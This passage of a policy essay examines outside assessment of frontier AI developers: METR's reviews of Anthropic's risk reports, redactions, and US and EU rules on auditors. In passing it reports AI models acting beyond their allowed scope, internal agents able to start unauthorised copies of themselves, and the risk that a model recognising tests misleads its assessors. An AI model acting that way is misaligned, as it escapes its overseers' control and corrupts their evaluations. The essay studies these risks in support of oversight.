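These figures mostly describe tasks with clear answers, and METR was uncertain how well they apply to messier work. The benchmarks were also increasingly saturated. Even so, the range of estimates is probably more useful than Anthropic's statement that it had not reached two, because the range shows how much the estimate depends on choices that Anthropic had until then made alone.

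Anthropic still had some control over the study. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, and METR disclosed the change. The evaluator who had been in talks about a job at Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work.

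### The evidence the public can't see

Readers can't check METR's central conclusion. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

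Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could "accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than commercial secrecy. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a detailed account of how one company achieved it could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another team with the same files might have settled on 1.5 or 2.5. Readers therefore have to trust both that METR examined the evidence and that it interpreted it well. The first would be enough if the hidden evidence were a simple fact, such as whether a filter was running.

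A second assessor with the same access could check that interpretation without revealing anything to competitors. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, which would at least help a second assessor decide where to start.

The terms of METR's reviews were changing while it worked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed another part of the August report under an older agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and expected different terms in future.

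Anthropic had announced those new terms a few days earlier. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gave up its veto and promised to redact only information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR could also say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

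In November, however, METR described a broader right to redact "any non-public information". This may be because the assessment began in August, before the announcement. The narrow categories may also cover more than they seem to, since much of what METR wanted to publish concerned how Anthropic builds its models. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said that evaluators would "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk, but the first major assessment published afterwards included the conclusions and little of the most important evidence.

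METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it still disclosed the redactions at the top of the assessment. This is some evidence that a right to describe redactions is worth having even when the assessor can't prevent them.

### Agreement on conclusions and on reasoning

The table compares METR's view of Anthropic's conclusions with its view of how the company supported or presented them.

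| Report and review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Very low risk, not fully negligible | Agreed | Mostly sound; significant issues with 5 of 16 claims |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Very low risk, not negligible | Agreed, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident | Several weak claims; tests may have missed misbehaviour |
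| Automated research, February report, reviewed May 2026 | Very low risk | Agreed because of other evidence | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| Automated research, August report, reviewed November 2026 | Low risk; threshold not reached | Agreed on risk; thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed | "Roughly two" would have informed readers better than "not yet" two |

A supporter of self-assessment could fairly point to the third column. Anthropic judged the size of the risk four times, and each time a critical outsider with access to internal evidence agreed. If the purpose of a check is to correct wrong verdicts, these reviews achieved it only on the question of the threshold.

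But the agreement is weak evidence that self-assessment works. The models were probably too limited to cause a catastrophe, so a bad method would have given the same answer as a good one. The agreement is also weak evidence that METR reviews carefully. If all four conclusions were right, a careful reviewer who endorses a correct conclusion 95 per cent of the time would endorse all four with probability $0.95^4$, or about 81 per cent, while a reviewer who approves everything would do so 100 per cent of the time.

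The criticisms are better evidence of METR's value, since a reviewer who approved everything would not have told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate. They also help readers judge how well supported a conclusion is, which the company's own label does not. Before May, readers of Anthropic's reports would have seen the risks from sabotage and automated research both labeled "very low", with no way of knowing that an outsider would find the case for one mostly adequate and the case for the other inadequate.

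The second and third reviews show a risk of requiring outside approval before a release. METR's confidence depended partly on what happened after Opus 4.6 was released. If METR had needed to decide beforehand, it would have been less sure about sabotage and might well have refused to endorse Anthropic's argument about automated research. Requiring its approval would then have delayed a model that, as far as anyone knows, turned out not to be dangerous. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how often accepting the same weak argument would let a dangerous model through.

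Outside scrutiny also led Anthropic to examine its own records more closely. After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering transcripts for METR, the company widened its search from roughly 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This was still self-assessment, and a Claude model did most of the reading, but Anthropic might not have widened the search if it had not been gathering transcripts for METR.

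Outsiders can also find behaviour that a company's report doesn't cover. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the UK AISI saw Mythos 5 take actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs.

These findings are a poor basis for generalising because they rest on one assessor's reviews of only four risk reports, all from Anthropic. The assessor, METR, has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but has not reviewed a risk report from any of them. The four reviews cover only misaligned behaviour and automated research, not biological weapons, so METR had no occasion in them to find the missing filter on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

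Anthropic also volunteered for outside review. A company has more reason to invite a review if it expects the reviewer to find its evidence reasonable, so companies that have never invited one may have weaker evidence. They might also have equally good evidence and want to avoid the trouble, and outsiders can't tell which is the case.

Nobody knows the true level of risk. When METR and Anthropic agree that a risk is very low, they could both be right or both be missing the same thing. METR's criticism of the alignment assessment shows how this might happen, since a model that recognises tests could mislead both of them.

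### Comparing developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR examined each company as a whole and did not wait for a particular release, so it could include models that customers had never seen.

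In exchange, the companies could redact information and withdraw without public notice, but they could not veto the final report. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of themselves, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months as the models improved, and planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

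METR had the same access to four competing companies over the same month, so it was unusually well placed to say which was managing the risk best. It chose not to, and tried to avoid inviting comparisons on capabilities or safety. This probably helped persuade the companies to take part, but it left readers without a comparison that no single developer could have supplied, because a developer normally has internal evidence only about its own models.

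## Laws and pledges that call for outside assessment

METR could review Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic allowed it. Several laws and public pledges now call for outside assessment, but most let the developer decide who does it, how thorough it is, or whether it happens. The table lists the main ones, starting with those that leave the developer the most choice.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Does an outsider have to assess the developer? | Who picks the outsider? |
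|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, but the developer must describe its use of outsiders | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, but the developer must describe its use of outsiders | The developer |
| Federal executive order | Signed in June 2026 | Only if the developer submits a model | The government |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Promised, with no penalty for breaking the promise | The developer |
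| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025 | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year | The developer |
| California's ASSURE Act | Introduced in December 2026 | Yes | The state |

### Disclosure in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models.

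The law requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. They must also state, in the report that accompanies each new model, how far third-party evaluators were involved, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. Neither duty requires them to use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first as "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer could probably comply by writing that it uses outside evaluators "as appropriate" and then reporting that it had used none.

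New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same rule as California's law about describing third parties. The two laws differ mainly in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for each repeated violation, while California allows 15 days and caps fines at $1 million.

The argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose what they find, and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims.

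Disclosure helps only if the evidence is reliable, and a disclosure law doesn't correct the developer's own mistakes. A duty to publish could not have revealed the missing filter on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because the company didn't know about it. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs stronger institutions for evaluating models. The state took a small step in September 2026, before the report came out, by creating a registry of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

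### Government review by invitation

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier version would have allowed 90 days, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes. The order explicitly creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

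Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that used the whole period would give the government considerably more time than most outside evaluators get. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company in a hurry could submit its model a few days before launch or not at all.

Outsiders also can't easily tell who is taking part. A classified benchmarking process determines which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). If a company releases a model without government testing, the public may not know whether the company refused or the model fell outside the definition. This secrecy weakens the main pressure to join a voluntary scheme, which is the embarrassment of staying out.

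A coalition of advocacy groups objected to the secrecy in a letter to Trump on 9 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups welcomed the administration's efforts but said its framework for reviewing models had to be public and that officials should develop it openly. They did not ask for the results of classified tests. Publishing the framework would reveal much less to an attacker than publishing those results, and it would let outsiders judge whether the review covers more than hacking.

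### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

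*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor". Committees of their boards would read the auditors' reports. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

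It is unclear what the auditors would examine. Rugaber and colleagues describe them as assessing whether a company's controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) describes them as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. These are different jobs, since an auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring software was running without learning anything about how its models behave. A model could also work as intended and still help someone build a weapon. Neither job includes judging whether the company has estimated its risks correctly.

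The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

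The companies therefore had four weeks to find an auditor, who would start up to a month before any minimum standards existed. The auditor could spend that month commenting on the draft standards and might improve them, but she would then be checking the company against rules she had helped write. This is a mild version of the conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had at Enron.

Anthropic and OpenAI already have embedded evaluators and could perhaps meet the deadline by naming one of those evaluators. The other signatories have fewer such relationships. Because so few specialists are available, some companies may well hire a large accounting or security firm instead. Such a firm would be better suited to auditing internal controls than to testing a model's abilities.

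The accord leaves the most important terms open. It sets no penalty and no deadline for auditors to finish, so a company that hired an auditor on 31 December and received the first report in 2029 would have kept its promise. None of the December commitments mentions publishing results or prevents a company from replacing an auditor whose draft it dislikes. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

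Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Public pressure does give the promise some force. The heads of the companies made it in public, and a poll cited by The Straits Times found that 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A company that openly missed the December deadline would attract bad publicity. But a narrow or superficial audit is harder to notice than a missed deadline, so public pressure will probably do more to make companies appoint auditors than to make the audits good.

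Companies can also drop voluntary pledges when competition increases, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise not to train models without adequate safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day he signed the accord that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the law behind it, the AI Act, is binding. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread across society. Companies can sign the code to show how they meet those duties, but those that don't sign must still demonstrate compliance in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

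Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and the ability to keep confidential information secure. The company must give them adequate access, time and resources. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

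Under the code, a company can skip outside evaluation if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has already been through the full process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A company that finds no qualified evaluators has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

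Both exceptions are reasonable, since it would be wasteful to retest a minor update and unfair to punish a company for a shortage of evaluators. But the developer is the first to decide whether each exception applies. It judges whether its new model is as safe as the old one, mostly from its own tests, so a developer that underestimates a model's risks can also excuse it from the outside tests that might expose the mistake. It also judges which evaluators qualify. The code does not specify how much more cautious a developer should be when an outside evaluation is missing, so two companies in the same position could reach opposite decisions.

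The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can challenge such judgments. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, far more than any of the American state laws allow. Four months is too short to show how strictly the Commission will read the exceptions.

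### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require developers to hire an outside auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as a shift from disclosure to verification. The rest of the law closely follows California's and New York's laws.

The audit duty applies to the same large developers, which have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up could therefore spend billions of dollars on a very powerful model and not have to be audited until the year after its revenue passed that threshold.

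The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. A model that helped with thousands of separate small frauds would fall outside the definition, however large the total loss.

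Developers must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The Act's duty to have a framework begins on the same day, so an auditor who arrived that January would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. At the current pace, each developer will have released three or four more major models before the audit duty begins.

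#### Independence and competence

The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and bars any payment that depends on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects these conditions to severely limit the choice of auditors at first, because accountants often lack the technical knowledge and AI researchers often lack experience with formal audits.

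These rules would exclude some existing assessors. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so it presumably could not hire Goodfire as its auditor. OpenAI could hire it, because the ban doesn't cover a competitor's stake in the auditor.

The ban also covers only the auditing organisation. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, but the Act does not require the auditor to remove them. An evaluator who was discussing a job with the developer could therefore stay on the team as long as the report disclosed the conflict.

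More seriously, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act has no rotation rule, no cooling-off period and no second assessor to re-check the work. Gujarat's original pollution audits had more safeguards and largely failed. Publishing the auditor's report would give Illinois one advantage over Gujarat, but a developer could still look for a lenient auditor each year.

#### What the auditor sees and reports

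The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can ban copying, restrict her notes and require her to read the materials on its premises. The Act does not mention testing the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that verifying compliance requires both, but a reluctant developer could argue that neither is a "material", and the Act provides no quick way to settle the dispute.

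Her report has to cover the following:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out
- the people who worked on the audit
- conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
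- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

This list is one of the law's better features because it would let readers see what the auditor examined as well as whether the developer passed. They could notice, for example, if the auditor had read policies but no logs. The signature attaches a person's name to the conclusion, and Enron showed that penalties and reputational damage deter more when they fall on the individuals who make the judgments.

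The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. These grounds are narrower than Anthropic's right to remove "any non-public information" from METR's November assessment, although "trade secrets" could cover much of the same material.

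State officials don't automatically see more than the public does. The developer sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the Act gives them access on request to a report "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected that they might sometimes have one. But the Act gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted copy, and without it they can't easily check whether the developer made the redactions honestly.

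#### Penalties

A developer that doesn't get the audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it doesn't follow its own framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue over these violations.

For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. Brundage and colleagues estimate the minimum cost of a moderate-assurance audit at about the same amount, so the first fine for skipping an audit might be no more than the price of the audit. Large developers will probably comply anyway, because openly defying a safety law would alarm customers and investors. The fines matter more because they formally establish that a company broke the law than because of the money.

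The rule against misleading statements could also give the White House accord some legal force. A company might be liable in Illinois if it announced an independent audit of its safety controls when none had taken place, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It would not be liable for skipping the audit if it never claimed that one had taken place.

### How a developer could pass and still be wrong

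Under the Illinois Act, the auditor checks compliance only with the section on frameworks, reports and public statements, although law firms usually describe the audit as covering the whole Act. The audit excludes the separate rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, except where the developer's own framework covers the same subjects.

The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the developer's estimate of the risk is right. Suppose a company's framework treats a model as dangerous if it scores above 80 per cent on a biology test. The model scores 70 per cent, and the company publishes the result and releases the model. The auditor confirms that staff ran the test, recorded the score accurately and followed the procedure for approving the release, so the company passes the audit. But if the test measures textbook knowledge and the danger is practical help in a laboratory,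 the model could be dangerous even though every statement in the audit report is true.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, which METR found inadequately supported, is an example of the gap. SB 315 requires a developer to carry out the assessments its framework describes and publish summaries of them. Anthropic could have met both requirements with the staff survey it used for that report.

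A compliance audit therefore says less about safety than readers might expect. Suppose that 20 per cent of developers' risk judgments are wrong, that 90 per cent of developers with correct judgments pass their audits, and that 80 per cent of those with wrong judgments also pass. These figures are invented. The chance that a developer's judgment is wrong, given that it passed, is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18$$

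So a pass would lower the chance of a wrong judgment only from 20 to 18 per cent, while a failure would raise it to 33 per cent. How much we learn from the audit depends on how strongly careless compliance correlates with bad judgment, which nobody has measured.

The audit may also reward vague promises, because a commitment to outside testing "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a commitment to outside testing of every major model. A company can also rewrite a threshold that its next model is about to cross, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor would then check the model against the new threshold.

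Compliance audits are still useful because they can establish whether a filter was running wherever the developer promised one in its framework. A reviewer who accepts a risk argument also needs to know that the tests behind it took place. But a developer could misleadingly advertise a clean compliance report as proof that its models are safe.

Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if the state judges it equivalent. Among other conditions, the federal rules must require independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". Read literally, this means auditors would review the risk judgment itself, which SB 315 doesn't clearly require of its own auditors. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it imposes no requirements.

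### Evaluators assigned by the state

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced California's proposed ASSURE Act (AB 1) on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. The state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers instead of letting them choose their own assessors, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.

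The bill responds partly to the security incidents of summer 2026. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of them, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. Much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies' voluntary accounts. AB 1 would require such incidents to be reported within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. It would also let state officials issue emergency orders.

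AB 1 would count a developer as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue. It would therefore cover well-funded start-ups with no customers, which Illinois's audit rule misses. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the bill would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model tenfold, to $10^{25}$ operations. The bill would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. METR and Anthropic have disagreed about how close Anthropic is to the early stages of this, so a state evaluator's view would be especially useful on that question.

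Having the state assign assessors addresses the main weakness of SB 315. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this could make assessors more truthful, although the experiment also changed how auditors were paid and how their work was re-checked. Embedded evaluators would also see decisions as they were made, while an annual auditor might arrive months later.

Having the state assign evaluators carries its own risks. A developer couldn't replace incompetent evaluators with better ones, and evaluators might come to depend on the officials who assign them. California would also draw on the same few hundred specialists as everyone else, many of whom have worked for or with the companies they would assess. A conflict-of-interest rule strict enough to exclude all of them might leave the state with nobody to assign.

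Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, though he expects its sponsors to fix some technical problems. He also supports SB 27, a more aggressive California bill that would limit the computing power developers can devote to AI research. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, backs both bills, but neither has passed.

### Who supports which rules

Anthropic and OpenAI each called the June executive order an important step, as did Google, according to Newsday. The companies had an obvious reason to like the order, which gave them a closer relationship with the government and imposed no new obligations. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

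The AI industry is divided over mandatory audits. Da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI backed SB 315 while industry trade groups opposed it. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* singles out the audit requirement as contentious among some of these groups. OpenAI's support is a point in the law's favour, since the company will have to pay for the audits. It also suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect them to be very burdensome.

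Support for AB 1 has come more from individual employees than from their employers. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports the bill and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will too, though these personal views don't commit either company. Mowshowitz expects critics to argue that such laws protect the leading developers from competition, and replies that the main restrictions would apply only to those developers. This is a good answer about AB 1's direct costs, but a small company approaching the threshold would still face a large jump in obligations.

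Other critics object to states making these rules at all. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws and note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Fifty different audit regimes would be wasteful, particularly with so few auditors. Developers might also spend their effort reconciling definitions instead of reducing risks.

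So far the state laws are fairly similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law uses the same template as the other two and prevents cities and counties from adding their own rules. Latham & Watkins think developers' existing compliance programmes will need only modest adjustments, except for the audit. Levi and colleagues say that New York counts a risk as catastrophic at 100 deaths or injuries, but Latham & Watkins describe its definition as consistent with the 50 used in Illinois. AB 1 would create larger differences by changing both the computing threshold and the test for a large developer.

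A single federal law with a real audit requirement would answer the critics and keep outside assessment. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), which covers the state proposals, quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that in 2027 governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in ...". The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill with its own audit terms, must pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 or be reintroduced in the next one.

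The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bipartisan draft that Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released for discussion in June, includes a section on governing frontier AI. Newsweek reports that it would also override, for three years after enactment, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it. If Congress enacted it unchanged in mid-2027, the override would last until mid-2030 and would probably block the Illinois audits due in 2028 and 2029. Developers could then go without a mandatory audit in the United States for those years, unless the federal law itself required one.

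## Who sets the standards and supervises the assessors

Under Illinois's law, an auditor will check a developer against a framework that the developer wrote, so if the framework is weak, the audit will be too. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which are much simpler than frontier AI, is a warning. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) notes that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

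Good criteria for frontier AI are harder to write. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that assessors often can't build tests that reliably measure what they're meant to, and that experts agree little on which risks matter most.

### A limit measured by prediction

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about one possible criterion. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how intelligent AI systems become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much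 smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure about the next word fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

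The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7), and that its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but he can't say what they will be. The best argument for his measure is that a limit on loss could apply before anyone knew which dangerous ability to test for.

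Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs, and the pretraining loss doesn't measure that improvement. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

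Kaplan also points out that each company tests its models on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. A company might even be able to raise or lower its score by choosing different code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments, or tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose that two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 910, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses per token are

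$$\frac{910}{1000} = 0.91 \qquad \frac{910}{1300} = 0.70$$

The model with more tokens seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, although it predicts no better than the other model. A developer close to a limit could appear further from it by switching to longer tokens.

A neutral body could easily fix some of this by keeping one secret set of texts, running every company's models on it, and dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. It would still need another measure for reinforcement learning and a way to confirm that each company had submitted its best model. But neither of the OpenAI essays named an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, whereas Kaplan suggested evaluators who work inside the companies.

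In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will monitor such figures. The details of that promise matter because Anthropic dropped the part of METR's autumn study about computing power before METR had reached a conclusion.

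### Who could write the criteria

Developers know the most about their models and can write criteria quickly. But each company's position in the exchange happened to suit its commercial interests, because a naive comparison of losses would put Anthropic closer to any limit than OpenAI. Kaplan's arguments are still good, but outsiders lack the data to check them fully.

Assessors have often seen evidence from several developers, and they have already written a standard for their own independence, AEF-1. But they may write rules that favour the services they already sell. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She is right about the gap, but her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule favouring accredited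 assessors.

Standards bodies bring companies, assessors and critics together, but they usually move slowly. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is the voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023 and is now updating.

Legislators have the most legitimacy and can force companies to comply, but they are badly placed to choose technical details because a number in a statute can become outdated long before anyone amends it. California's computing threshold for frontier models has been in force for less than a year, and AB 1 would already cut it tenfold.

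An agency can revise its rules without a new law but, like CAISI, could come under political pressure. California almost chose this option. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a new state commission write two sets of standards for AI audits, a minimum set for legal compliance and an advanced set for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. Legislators later dropped the commission.

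The work is probably best divided among legislators, an agency and assessors. Legislators should decide how much risk the public should bear, because that is a question of values. An agency could turn their decision into criteria that assessors can test, and assessors could design the tests. Developers should comment publicly, since they will spot mistakes that nobody else can, but they should not have a veto.

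### Tools for supervising assessors

Good criteria don't help if assessors apply them badly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, so most assessors have worked without much supervision.

Registration puts assessors on a public list that a supervisor can remove them from. Accreditation requires someone to judge their competence before they start. Neither shows how an assessor behaves on the job. For example, Gujarat's pollution auditors had to renew their certification every two years and still falsified readings on a large scale.

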